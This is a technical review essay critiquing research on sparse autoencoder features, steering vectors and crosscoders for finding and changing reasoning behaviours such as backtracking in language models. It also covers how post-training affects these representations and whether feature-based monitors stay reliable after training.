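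The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the cue has a stable direction and reasoning doesn't. If all backtracking shared one direction, however the model worded it, the penalty would preserve that direction just as it preserves the cue. The theorem therefore shows that sparse coding loses reasoning if reasoning has no stable direction, but it doesn't show whether reasoning has one. The problem also isn't specific to SAEs, because g averages to zero, so subtracting the average activation on other text from the average on reasoning text would also return only the cue. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, which is about the right weight to give it.

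They prove a similar result for Top-K SAEs, where the expected share recovered is at most

K/(k − 1) · (2 log(2(k − 1)) + 2)

With 5 active features and 400 dimensions, the bound is 19%. Practical SAEs use far more active features. Those that Wang and colleagues trained use 128, which puts the bound above 100%, so it rules nothing out. If all 128 represented the varied part, they would keep about 80% of it. In practice many of them will represent other aspects of the text, but the argument is still much weaker for Top-K SAEs than the first table suggests.

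### Putting the words into other text

Ma and colleagues tested six open models, mainly two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and the distilled DeepSeek model that Galichin and colleagues had studied, for which they used the same SAE. They took reasoning text from two collections, one of hard maths problems and one of general questions, and compared it with text from the Pile, a large mixture of web pages, books and academic writing. In total, they tested 22 combinations of model, layer, collection and ranking method.

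They ranked features by Cohen's d, the difference between a feature's average activity on the two kinds of text, divided by the standard deviation. They measured a feature's activity on a passage as its highest strength at any token. They kept the top 100 features per configuration and found the tokens where each was most active. They then inserted a few of these tokens into 64-token passages from the Pile. They tried eight ways of doing this, most with three single tokens and some with one or two short phrases, and kept the one with the largest effect.

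Ma and colleagues also measured that effect with Cohen's d, this time comparing 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones. They called a feature token-driven if d was at least 0.8, partially token-driven from 0.5 to 0.8, weakly token-driven from 0.2 to 0.5, and context-dependent below 0.2. A feature also counted as context-dependent if the effect was not statistically significant. If activity followed a normal distribution, a d of 0.8 would mean that a random altered passage activates the feature more strongly than a random unaltered one 71% of the time. At 0.2, this would happen 56% of the time, so "weakly token-driven" includes features that the tokens hardly affect.

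| Configurations | Features with any effect (d ≥ 0.2) | Features with a large effect (d ≥ 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 and distilled DeepSeek (14) | 45–90% | 23–66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2) | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma 2, two sizes (4) | 43–56% | 1–8% |
| Gemma 3 with other ranking methods (2) | 95–96% | 59–65% |

The abstract gives a range of 45% to 90% for all 22 configurations, but that range applies to the 14 main ones. Averaged over those 14, the inserted tokens had a large effect on 44% of features, a medium effect on 12%, a weak effect on 18% and a negligible one on 26%. It is fair to say that most of these features respond to a few words in Gemma 3, but large effects were rare in Gemma 2.

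In eight of the 14 main configurations, a few inserted tokens raised the features' activity by more standard deviations, on average, than real reasoning text did. But the averages can be misleading. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 at layer 22, the mean activity of maths features rose from 417 to 550 after injection, close to the 558 on real reasoning. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning, so the injected words reproduced the strongest activations much better than the typical ones.

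The experiment also needed a control with random tokens, because three stray words at the start of a passage may disturb a model's activations whatever the words are. In that same configuration, putting the tokens there was the most effective method for 70% of features. Even a feature for reconsidering should respond somewhat to "wait", since the word is good evidence that the model is about to reconsider. That could explain a weak effect, but probably not a large one.

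### Counterexamples written by a language model

The remaining features were context-dependent, and a few words could not activate them. Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to examine up to 20 of these per configuration. They gave Gemini the passages and tokens where a feature was most active, and it proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote texts to test whether the feature could be separated from reasoning. In each round it wrote five candidate false positives, which contain the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and five candidate false negatives, which paraphrase reasoning that had strongly activated the feature.

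The researchers ran each candidate through the model under study. A candidate false positive counted if the feature's activity exceeded half its maximum on the original reasoning samples, and a candidate false negative counted if activity stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after finding three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds. Three quarters of features needed no more than two rounds.

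One feature in the smaller Gemma 3 was active on solutions to simple word problems, including one in which Lily loses one of her six stamps. It was just as active on a passage about cleaning that begins "First, I need to wipe the table." It was nearly inactive on a rewritten solution to the stamp problem that included the sentence "She lost 1 stamp so subtraction is the right step." The feature seems to detect the phrase "First, I need to", which was also Gemini's conclusion.

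None of the 248 features examined in the 14 main configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Gemini was highly confident in 236 of these verdicts. Six of the other 12 concerned the distilled DeepSeek model on maths problems, which is the closest case to a reasoning model reading its own kind of reasoning. The remaining eight configurations added 126 more examinations, with the same outcome. (An appendix on how quickly the searches finished counts 153 features in the main experiments instead of 248. Three of them used all ten rounds, so their verdicts may rest on fewer counterexamples.)

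The result of zero out of 248 partly reflects how hard the test is to pass. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind, and three successes were enough to count against a feature. This shows that counterexamples exist, but gives little information about how often the feature is wrong on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues also didn't run the procedure on less contested features, such as one for French. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether reasoning features are unusually bad or almost any SAE feature would fail.

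Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One supposedly non-reasoning passage describes someone assembling a bookshelf who looks for the pre-drilled holes to work out which board goes at the bottom, which most people would call reasoning. In one false negative, the original passage contains a plan for approaching a question about the ethics of AI, but the paraphrase only asserts that the risks are greatest during data collection. A feature for planning should be inactive on the paraphrase, because the plan is gone. Gemini both wrote the texts and gave the final verdict, so no independent judge caught cases like these.

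A false negative can also result from feature absorption. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes this as an effect of the pressure for sparsity, which keeps a general feature, such as one for maths, from activating when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, is active. If paraphrasing activates a more specific reasoning feature, the general one may not activate even though the SAE still represents the reasoning.

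Wang and colleagues built on this work and avoided several of these problems by measuring how often each feature was right instead of searching for cases where it was wrong. Besides the passages without cue words, they tested passages that kept the cue words but dropped the reasoning, such as "Please wait by the entrance." Their per-token features failed on backtracking without cue words, which supports the criticism on a different model and with a fairer method. But their chunk-averaged feature, which also came from an SAE, detected 66% of those passages and largely stayed inactive on passages that had only the cues. It would still fail a strict test of semantic invariance, since it missed a third of the passages. Even so, part of the problem seems to be encoding one token at a time, which SAEs don't have to do.

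### What steering can add

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering study. They took the three highest-ranked maths features from layer 22 of the larger Gemma 3 and added each one's direction at twice its highest observed strength.

| Feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper describes this as minimal changes or degradations, but the abstract mentions only minimal changes. The abstract's description fits feature 578 but not feature 1053, which cut accuracy on GPQA by almost two thirds, to 13.6%. Guessing would score about 25% because GPQA questions have four options, so the lower score suggests that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer.

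The study tested only three features at one nonzero strength, so it can't show whether these directions are unrelated to reasoning or the steering was too strong. A random direction of the same length might have done similar damage. Galichin and colleagues also steered at twice the maximum and mostly saw small gains, though with other features in another model. Ma and colleagues treat the study as supplementary and argue that steering is a poor test of what a feature represents, since a direction may work only by making words such as "wait" more likely.

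In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of making a model use a given strategy, such as backtracking or verification. On AIME problems, steering with their features produced the intended strategy in 76% of cases, while directly raising the probability of that strategy's keywords did so in 41%. They conclude that the features encode something deeper than keywords.

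This is evidence that the directions do more than promote a short list of words. It doesn't answer the objection, which is about when a feature is active, not what adding its direction does. A feature could be active only at the word "alternatively" and still have a direction that makes the model try another approach.

The comparison with keywords is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Fang and colleagues steered at the last layer. Adding a fixed vector there shifts the probabilities of tokens across the model's whole vocabulary, in nearly the same pattern at every step. In effect, they compared raising the probability of a few keywords with raising and lowering the probabilities of thousands of tokens at once, and the broader change worked better. Answering the objection would require running the cue and paraphrase tests on these same features.

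### Which features the tests covered

The researchers tested only the features they had selected, and their selection method favoured features that track wording. They used the Pile as the comparison text, so features for topic or tone could rank highly. Galichin and colleagues had at least compared two kinds of text about the same problems. Scoring each passage by a feature's highest activation also favours features that respond sharply to one token over those that stay moderately active through a whole argument.

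The 64-token limit matters for the same reason. Ma and colleagues describe the inputs both as chunks and as texts cut off after 64 tokens. If most were the openings of longer solutions, that would explain why so many features detect phrases like "First, I need to" and "To tackle this effectively". A long chain of thought rarely backtracks in its first 64 tokens, so features for backtracking would have had little chance of being selected. It is unclear whether the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues found were among the candidates, because the ranking method was different. Of the six models, only the distilled DeepSeek model is a reasoning model as defined here. The researchers measured the features in all six while the models processed finished text, not while they generated their own reasoning.

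One finding suggests the problem goes beyond a poor choice of contrast. If a model had a few general features for reasoning, they should rank highly on both collections of reasoning text. In the Gemma 3 models, the two collections shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features.

### One feature or many

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to whether a single feature represents reasoning and nothing else. A feature that mixes a cue with reasoning could fail their tests while still carrying information about both. Suppose the encoder adds 0.9 for the cue and 0.4 for reasoning, then subtracts 0.4 from the total. The feature's strength is 0.9 when both are present, 0.5 with the cue alone and 0 with reasoning alone. Because the cue alone gives more than half the maximum and reasoning alone gives less than 5% of it, both kinds of counterexample succeed. Yet when the cue is present, the feature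 is almost twice as strong if the model is also reasoning.

Information about reasoning could also be spread over many features. One feature might respond to "wait", another to "scrap that" and a third to "going back to the start". Each would fail semantic invariance, because a paraphrase can avoid its phrase. A detector that checks all three would miss far fewer backtracks, but it would still detect only wording. Alternatively, several features might each carry a weak signal about the reasoning itself, and these signals might become reliable only when a monitor adds them together.

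There is little evidence so far that these features track reasoning rather than its wording. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) ranked features by how much their average activity differed between two classes of examples defined by a reward signal. The differences were consistent but small, at around 0.1, and spread over many features. The paper interprets two highly discriminative features, one that responded to mathematical symbols and another that responded mostly to words such as "think", "remember" and "must". Many weak detectors of wording would produce the same pattern as a distributed representation of reasoning. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to test the features' combined score as they would a single feature, by adding the cue words without the reasoning and then rewriting the reasoning without the cue words.

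## What does post-training change in the model's representations?

Post-training could improve a model's reasoning by creating new representations or by teaching the model to use existing ones differently. If it mostly reuses existing representations, a monitor will probably still be able to read features found in an earlier version of the model. But a dictionary learned from that earlier version won't contain any new representations.

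Galichin and colleagues found almost none of their 46 features in the base model, which suggests that post-training creates new features. Other experiments, including one on the same pair of models, suggest that it reuses features the base model already has.

### A backtracking direction in the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with the reasoning model DeepSeek made from it by distilling R1. They had the reasoning model answer 300 questions and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences where it backtracked. To build a steering vector for backtracking, they averaged the layer 10 activations from 13 to 8 tokens before each backtrack and subtracted the average over all the reasoning. This window usually falls at the start of the preceding sentence, before the model has written "Wait", and it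 gave a better steering vector than the backtracking sentence itself.

They computed this vector from the reasoning model's activations and from the base model's activations on the same text. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model's activations made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The reasoning model's own vector had a similar effect. Neither vector had this effect on the base model. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something relevant to backtracking, perhaps a more abstract concept, and that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to it by backtracking.

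The paper shows the size of the steering effect only in charts, as the share of words that are "wait" or "hmm". This measure becomes less reliable as steering gets stronger. GPT-4o judged 63% of sentences containing a keyword to be backtracking without steering, but only 48% under strong steering. In their own reading, the researchers judged about 83% to be backtracking. The increase in keywords therefore overstates the increase in backtracking, though backtracking probably did increase.

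The layer-10 vector induced backtracking much more than random noise did, though noise had some effect, and much more than vectors for other kinds of reasoning step, such as deduction. It doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but" when projected onto the model's output vocabulary. Vectors from later layers do, but they are worse at inducing backtracking, so the layer-10 vector must work through something that the later layers compute.

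However, the direction is a poor monitor for backtracking. It is present in activations almost everywhere, and the researchers found cases where the model backtracked without it, as well as cases where it was strongly active but the model didn't backtrack. They suspect that it is one of several signals the model combines.

Two parts of the argument need more support. The two models' vectors have a cosine of 0.74, which is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but closely related models probably share most of their directions. Comparing their vectors for an unrelated contrast, such as whether a sentence is about geometry, would show whether 0.74 is high or low for this pair. The base model's failure to respond is also limited evidence, because the model might reconsider without writing "wait" or "hmm".

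### Steering the base model at moments chosen by the reasoning model

If a base model already has the necessary skills, activating them at the right times should make it reason well. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested this on nine pairs of base and reasoning models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2026).

To get a list of skills, they first trained a very small SAE on each reasoning model. Its input was the average activation of each sentence, from about 430,000 sentences of reasoning, and it could use at most three features per sentence. The final dictionaries had 5 to 15 features, which a language model labelled as kinds of reasoning step. For one model, a person labelled the 15 features without seeing these labels. Eight labels matched and six matched partly. The partial matches were mostly cases where the person described the subject matter while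 the language model described the type of step.

Retraining this SAE with different random seeds gave matching features 93% of the time, using a cosine of 0.7 as the threshold. However, an appendix describes directions within a single dictionary as nearly parallel, with cosines near 1. If this was true of the retrained SAEs, a match at 0.7 is little evidence that they learned the same features.

Next, the researchers trained one steering vector per category in the base model. They ran the reasoning model's text through both models and found the tokens where the two models' predictions differed. The SAE assigned each of these tokens a category, and training adjusted that category's vector to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token. A small network learned how strongly to apply the vector.

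To answer a new question, both models predict each next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token. If they disagree, the SAE picks a category from the reasoning model's activation, and the base model chooses the token with that category's vector added. The measure of success is

share of gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model accuracy − base accuracy)

Models trained by reinforcement learning recovered about 76% of the gap on average, and distilled models about 11%. The 11% figure matches the average over two of the paper's three benchmarks, GSM8K (school maths problems) and MATH500. Including the third lowers it to 8.5%. The fairest comparison is between three reasoning models built on the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell gives accuracy for the base model, the hybrid and the reasoning model, followed by the share of the gap recovered.

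| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5 → 95.5 → 97.2 (94%) | 61.1 → 81.8 → 95.8 (60%) |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 69.4 → 78.4 → 97.6 (32%) | 61.0 → 66.4 → 97.5 (15%) |
| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning on reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 69.7 → 77.9 → 97.9 (29%) | 60.9 → 66.3 → 98.3 (14%) |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. Their control experiments support the claim about reinforcement learning. In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing categories at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

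The second half is less certain. At 32 billion parameters, the hybrid steered about 12% of tokens for the model trained by reinforcement learning and about 23% for the distilled one, so the distilled model differed from its base model about twice as often. Some of these differences may be stylistic, since a distilled model imitates another model's writing. A handful of vectors might fail to reproduce so many changes even if none of the changes involved a new skill. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery could reflect a limitation of their vectors.

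Even for reinforcement learning, "when" includes deciding that a step needs checking, which may be the harder part of reasoning. The base model never has to make that decision in this experiment, because the reasoning model reads every token of the hybrid's work and its disagreements determine where the base model changes course. The hybrid also recovered the largest share of the gap on MATH500, 95%, with the smallest model, where reinforcement learning had improved accuracy by only 9 points. For the two largest models, where it had added 24 and 35 points, 40–50% of the gap remained.

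### Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

A more direct test is to let reinforcement learning train only steering vectors. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski et al., 2025) froze all of a model's weights and trained one vector per layer, rewarding correct answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, this meant training about 131,000 parameters instead of eight billion.

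On GSM8K, the vectors raised the instruction-tuned Llama model from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same score as training all its weights. Other results were mixed. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained and tested on MATH, reached 51.4% with the vectors and 44.5% with full training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 4 to 7 points lower with vectors than with full training in every comparison. Several base models scored around 1% before training but solved the same problems quite often after full training. The reward required the answer in a specified format, so a good part of what these models learned from the vectors may have been how to present an answer.

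The researchers interpret the results as evidence that reasoning skills already exist in the base model, on the working assumption that a vector can only amplify existing features. A slightly weaker argument doesn't need this assumption. The vectors are the same for every token of every problem, so they carry no information about the question, and the frozen weights must do all the problem-specific computation. This shows that reinforcement learning could get most of its improvement without new representations, but full training may still produce that improvement in a different way.

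A follow-up paper, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), examined what such vectors do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.9% accuracy over six maths benchmarks with vectors in all layers and 43.8% with full training. Before training, the model scored 14.3% when it sampled words from its predicted probabilities, as it did during training, and 24.8% when it always chose the most likely word.

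They also trained vectors one layer at a time. A single vector in the best layer reached 40.1%. One in the last layer reached 29.4%, mainly by making the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without a vector, raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about a third of the improvement from full training measured from the sampling baseline.

This qualifies the finding that a steered base model recovers 76% of the gap. Some of the gap between these base models and their reinforcement-trained versions has little to do with reasoning, and almost any method that gets the model to begin its answer properly will recover that part. A better beginning can't explain all of the improvement, because a vector in a middle layer did much better than one in the last layer. The benefit of the middle layers is harder to explain. The researchers found that an early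 vector's effect does not turn into the vector they trained for a later layer, so different layers seem to improve performance in different ways.

### Comparing two models with one dictionary

The experiments so far test directions that the researchers already had a reason to look for. Model diffing compares a model's representations before and after training more broadly, and one tool for this is a crosscoder, an SAE that reads two models at once. Both models process the same token, giving activations xᴬ before training and xᴮ after it. The crosscoder computes one set of strengths from both:

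z = ReLU(Wᴬxᴬ + Wᴮxᴮ + b)

It then rebuilds each activation from those strengths, with a separate set of directions for each model:

x̂ᴬ = z₁f₁ᴬ + … + zₘfₘᴬ + cᴬ

x̂ᴮ = z₁f₁ᴮ + … + zₘfₘᴮ + cᴮ

A feature that helps to rebuild only the trained model's activations will have a large fᵢᴮ and an fᵢᴬ near zero. The usual score is

rᵢ = ‖fᵢᴮ‖ / (‖fᵢᴬ‖ + ‖fᵢᴮ‖)

which is 0.5 for a feature that both models share equally, close to 1 for one found only after training, and close to 0 for one that training removed.

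In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used this to compare training methods. They trained two copies of the same base model on the same data, one by supervised fine-tuning on written solutions and one by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning produced many features with scores above 0.8, and others close to 0. Reinforcement learning produced few of either. Fine-tuning also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of common sense from 77.6% to 30.1%, while reinforcement learning lowered it only to 76.1%.

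This agrees with Venhoff's split between the two kinds of training, but a crosscoder can make shared features look new. Shi and colleagues used an L1-type penalty, which penalizes a feature's contribution to each model separately. As with an ordinary SAE, each contribution shrinks by λ/2, or to zero if it was smaller than that. Suppose a feature contributes 0.3 to the base model's activation and 1 to the trained model's, and λ is 0.6. The crosscoder learns contributions of 0 and 0.7. The score should be 1/1.3, or 0.77, but it is 1, so a feature that training strengthened looks as if training created it.

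The same penalty applied to reinforcement learning, where few features looked new, so the difference between the two methods is probably real. It is less clear whether fine-tuning created many new features or changed the strength of many old ones enough to push them past the cut-off.

A crosscoder can also miss real differences. A shared feature reduces the error for both models, so a limited dictionary will favour shared features over a feature for a rare change in one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses this by reserving some features for each model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also reserves room for differences, and tests this on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a narrow, known quirk. It found a feature linked to the quirk in all ten models, while the other crosscoders did so in at most six.

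### Reading one model at a time

The single set of strengths also doesn't show which model made a feature active. Feeding in one model's activation and leaving the other input empty fails to show this when the models are very similar, as Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*. Suppose both inputs are usually 2 and the correct strength is also 2. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the right result, and so do weights of 3 and −2, so training doesn't favor either pair. But the first model's activation alone would give a strength of 1 with the first pair and 6 with the second.

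Only the sum of the two weights is reliable, so Yu and colleagues feed one model's activation into both inputs, read the strengths, and repeat with the other model. They call this the swap readout.

The point may affect another of Shi's results. To find features responsible for good performance on new tasks, Shi and colleagues encoded the base model and the reinforcement-trained model separately, each through its own part of the crosscoder. They selected 50 features in one model and 16 in another. Amplifying these features in the base model corrected 12–56% of the answers that it had got wrong and the trained model had got right. But the tests were multiple choice, and a base model that guessed again would correct 20–25% of its mistakes. Without random features for comparison, the smaller gains are weak evidence of reuse.

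Yu and colleagues applied their readout to on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own reasoning and a teacher model scores every token. As in reinforcement learning, the student learns from its own attempts, but the teacher gives far more detailed feedback than a single reward. They used three teachers and ran the student on the same 3 million tokens of text before and after training to compare the two versions.

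No feature belonged mainly to the trained student, and it gained none of the features found mainly in its teachers. More than 98% of the frequently used features changed by less than 20% in how often they were active. With the teacher that changed the student most, some of the largest changes were in features for words that steer the reasoning:

| Feature responds to | Change in the student | Difference between teacher and original student |
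|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | −35% | −34% |
| "So", "Therefore" | −35% | −36% |
| "maybe", "perhaps" | +42% | +52% |

These students were already distilled reasoning models, so they had less to learn than a base model would. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned a base model on the teacher's own solutions. This also added no features, in contrast to Shi's result. Yu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Shi's solutions came from a separate, stronger model.

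They then tested whether changes in how the student uses old features can affect its accuracy. They took the feature changes caused by this first round of fine-tuning and added them to the activations of a student that had skipped it. Its accuracy rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the 21.9% of the student that had been through both stages. Shuffling the changes so that they applied to the wrong features lowered accuracy to 15.9%. The gain is small and its 95% interval is wide (0.5 to 6 points), but the experiment includes a shuffled-feature control, which many steering experiments lack.

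Yu and colleagues found no new features, but this is much better evidence against a large set of new features than against one or two. The two students' activations differed by only 7–12% of their length, so training puts little pressure on the crosscoder to use features for the difference. Yu and colleagues also used a standard BatchTopK crosscoder, a type that missed at least half of the narrow quirks in the *Delta-Crosscoder* test.

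### How old directions can become new features

These results are consistent with the finding that Galichin's features appear only after fine-tuning. Galichin and colleagues studied a distilled model, and both Shi and Venhoff found the most evidence of something new in models distilled from a stronger one. Venhoff and colleagues also tested the same pair of models, and steering the base model recovered essentially none of the gap between them.

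Ward's result is harder to reconcile, since it concerns that same pair and finds a backtracking direction in the base model. But both papers can be right, because a base model can contain a direction without an SAE learning a feature for it. An SAE learns a feature for a direction when the direction is strongly active on some tokens and inactive on most. Suppose the amount of some direction in a base model's activations varies only between 0.9 and 1.1 across tokens. An SAE can include the average in its constant term and ignore the variation. If fine-tuning makes the same direction jump to 3 just before the model reconsiders, an SAE trained afterwards will probably give it a feature.

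Ward's vector works best at layer 10, while Galichin and colleagues looked at layer 19. The base model may already compute, in its early layers, a signal that something needs rechecking. Fine-tuning could then add later processing that turns this signal into a decision to backtrack, along with new features for that decision. This would also explain why adding the vector has no visible effect in the base model. It is still a hypothesis, because nobody has traced the connection between the two layers.

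### Using an old feature to monitor a new model

The type of post-training is a reasonable first guide to whether features used for monitoring will still be present afterward. A feature found before reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation has a good chance of remaining. Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning is riskier because it may remove old features and add others that the old dictionary can't represent, which would increase the reconstruction error. Yu and colleagues found that a crosscoder trained before their first round of fine-tuning reconstructed the new model's activations just as accurately as the old model's.

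Even then, a detector can lose sensitivity. The "Wait" feature was active 35% less often, although both versions of the student read the same text. A monitor that used this feature to count reflections, with an unchanged threshold, would have counted about a third fewer. Someone reading its output might mistake the lower count for a sign that the model had become less reflective.

Post-training can also change the effect of a direction. Ward's direction triggered backtracking in the reasoning model but had no visible effect in the base model. A label that describes a feature's effect therefore has to be tested again after training, even if the feature looks the same. Steering vectors can also work less well when moved between versions of a model. When Sinii and colleagues moved vectors trained on a base model into its instruction-tuned version, the vectors gave 55–94% of the benefit of that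 version's own vectors. Vectors from the maths version of Qwen2.5-7B made the instruction-tuned version worse.

A developer can check most of this with little effort by running the old and new models on the same labelled text and comparing how often the feature detects what it should. The text should include reasoning written by the new model, because post-training also changes what the model writes. This check can't reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to label. A crosscoder might, but the standard kind is least reliable for narrow changes, including some that are most important for a safety monitor to detect.

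## Can steering change how a model reasons, and does it help?

A steered model may write "wait" more often without reconsidering anything, which changes only its style. If it drops one method and tries another, its strategy has changed. Neither change guarantees more correct answers. Most steering experiments measure only one of these three outcomes, and readers can easily mistake a result about style or strategy for one about accuracy.

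### Vectors for labelled behaviours

Before their experiments with base models, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested ordinary difference-of-averages vectors on three distilled DeepSeek models (*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, 2025). They compared 100 chains of thought from R1 with 100 answers from GPT-4o and defined six behaviours: restating the task, deducing, recalling knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty and backtracking. GPT-4o then labelled these behaviours in the distilled models' answers to 500 tasks written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Restating and deducing took up similar shares of the text in reasoning models and ordinary ones, so the researchers steered only the other four.

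For each labelled passage, they averaged the activations over up to ten tokens. They started from the token just before the passage, where the model settles on what to write next. They then subtracted the average over all the text. To choose a layer, they could have added each vector at every layer in turn and rerun the model, but that takes a lot of computing. They estimated the result from a gradient instead:

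estimated effect = v · ∂L/∂x

Here x is the activation just before a labelled passage, and L measures how far the model's next-token prediction moves. A large estimate means the vector changes the next word, whether or not the new word belongs to the behaviour. The researchers also ruled out early layers where the vectors closely resembled the model's representations of single tokens, which lowers the risk of picking a vector that just stands for a word. In the Llama version, layer 12 of 32 was best for all four behaviours.

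On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors for backtracking and uncertainty increased the share of text that GPT-4o labelled with those behaviours, and subtracting them reduced it. The paper shows the size of these effects only in a chart. The two vectors point in moderately similar directions, so steering towards uncertainty may also produce more backtracking.

One published example applies the vector for recalling knowledge to a question about drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. Without steering, the model writes that 13 of the 52 cards are hearts and soon starts calculating. With steering, it also names the four suits, counts the 39 other cards and gives more background on combinations. It still solves the problem the same way, so here the steering mostly changed the style.

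The result for backtracking may be more than that, because the label requires the model to abandon its approach. But GPT-4o labels sentences from the text alone, so it may apply this label to any sentence that starts with "Wait, perhaps". Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that it produced both false positives and false negatives. Their evaluation measured how often the behaviours occurred, not whether the answers were right, and every response stopped after 1,000 tokens.

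### Choosing features by their effect on words

The experiment by Fang and colleagues, which compared steering with raising the probability of keywords, gives better evidence of changed strategy. It covered five strategies: restating the problem, planning, backtracking, verifying by another method and reasoning from a hypothesis. The researchers selected features in two stages. They first multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix U that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token:

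Lᵢ = fᵢᵀU

This shows how much a unit of feature i directly raises or lowers each token's score. They kept a feature if the ten tokens it raised most included at least two keywords for a strategy, each raised by more than 0.1. The keywords for backtracking were "earlier", "previous", "initial" and "back". This left 143 of 65,536 features in the distilled DeepSeek model and 357 in Qwen3-8B.

The second stage tested the remaining features by steering the model with them. The model continued 50 partial solutions to old AIME problems for 512 tokens, with and without steering, and GPT-4o judged whether the steered text showed more of the strategy. For each strategy, the researchers kept the feature that succeeded most often. They then tested these features on 200 responses to newer AIME problems and 200 to GPQA, with three language models voting on each pair.

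| Method | Average control, AIME | Average control, GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the probability of keywords | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Inserting an instruction into the reasoning | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Difference-of-averages vector | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| SAE feature | 0.76 | 0.87 |

In the DeepSeek model on AIME, the advantage over ordinary vectors was large for verification (0.76 versus 0.48) but negligible for backtracking (0.69 versus 0.67).

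A score of 0.76 means that in 76% of cases the judges counted more occurrences of the strategy in the steered text than in the unsteered text, even if the difference was only one. Steering that changed the text at random would therefore score well above zero. If the counts were tied in a fifth of cases, it would score 0.40. The SAE feature for reasoning from a hypothesis scored only 0.41 in the DeepSeek model on AIME, so it might have had no effect. Steering with random directions would show whether it did.

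The judges seem adequate, since their verdicts matched those of human annotators in 82% of 200 cases. GPT-4o had also helped choose the features, but the SAE method's advantage remained when the researchers dropped GPT-4o as a judge and required the other two to agree (0.72 against 0.58 on AIME). The comparison still favors the SAE method in a way that is harder to correct, because the method tries many candidates and keeps the best on nearly the same test later used to score it.

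In one example, the model checks values of m one at a time. Raising the probability of "another" makes it write that word, but it keeps checking values. Steering with the feature for verification makes it suggest a different approach, based on a known polynomial that generates primes. Fang and colleagues picked this example, but together with the agreement between judges and humans, it suggests that steering with their features often changes the model's strategy.

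### Correcting answers that were wrong

Fang and colleagues also tested whether changing strategy can correct a failed solution. They sampled eight responses to each problem and kept only the wrong ones. They added "wait" to the end of the failed reasoning to make the model continue, then steered the continuation. A small network, which they call a router, chose among 15 features, three for each strategy. It had learned from other problems which features tended to correct which failed solutions.

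| Model and test | Wrong answers | Corrected with "wait" alone | With an ordinary vector | With an SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek, MATH-500 | 495 | 21% | 22% | 33% |
| Distilled DeepSeek, AIME 2025 | 163 | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Distilled DeepSeek, GPQA | 878 | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 141 | 18% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 73 | 7% | 8% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 641 | 5% | 8% | 12% |

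The best rate is 33%, and the rates on AIME are 6% and 14%. These are percentages of the answers that were initially wrong, as is the average 7% advantage over "wait" alone, which the abstract describes as an improvement in accuracy. On MATH-500, the DeepSeek model gave about 4,000 answers, of which 495 were wrong. Steering corrected about 59 more of these than "wait" did, which would raise overall accuracy by about 1.5 points. For Qwen3-8B, the gain would be about 0.2 points.

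Even this gain depends on knowing which answers are wrong. The researchers used the answer key, which nobody has in normal use. A system that steered every solution would also steer the roughly 3,500 correct ones, and making 59 of those wrong would cancel the gain. The paper does not report how steering affects correct answers.

The GPQA results are also weak compared with guessing. The steered models corrected 12% of their wrong answers, but each question has four options, so a model that always dropped its wrong answer and guessed among the other three would correct a third.

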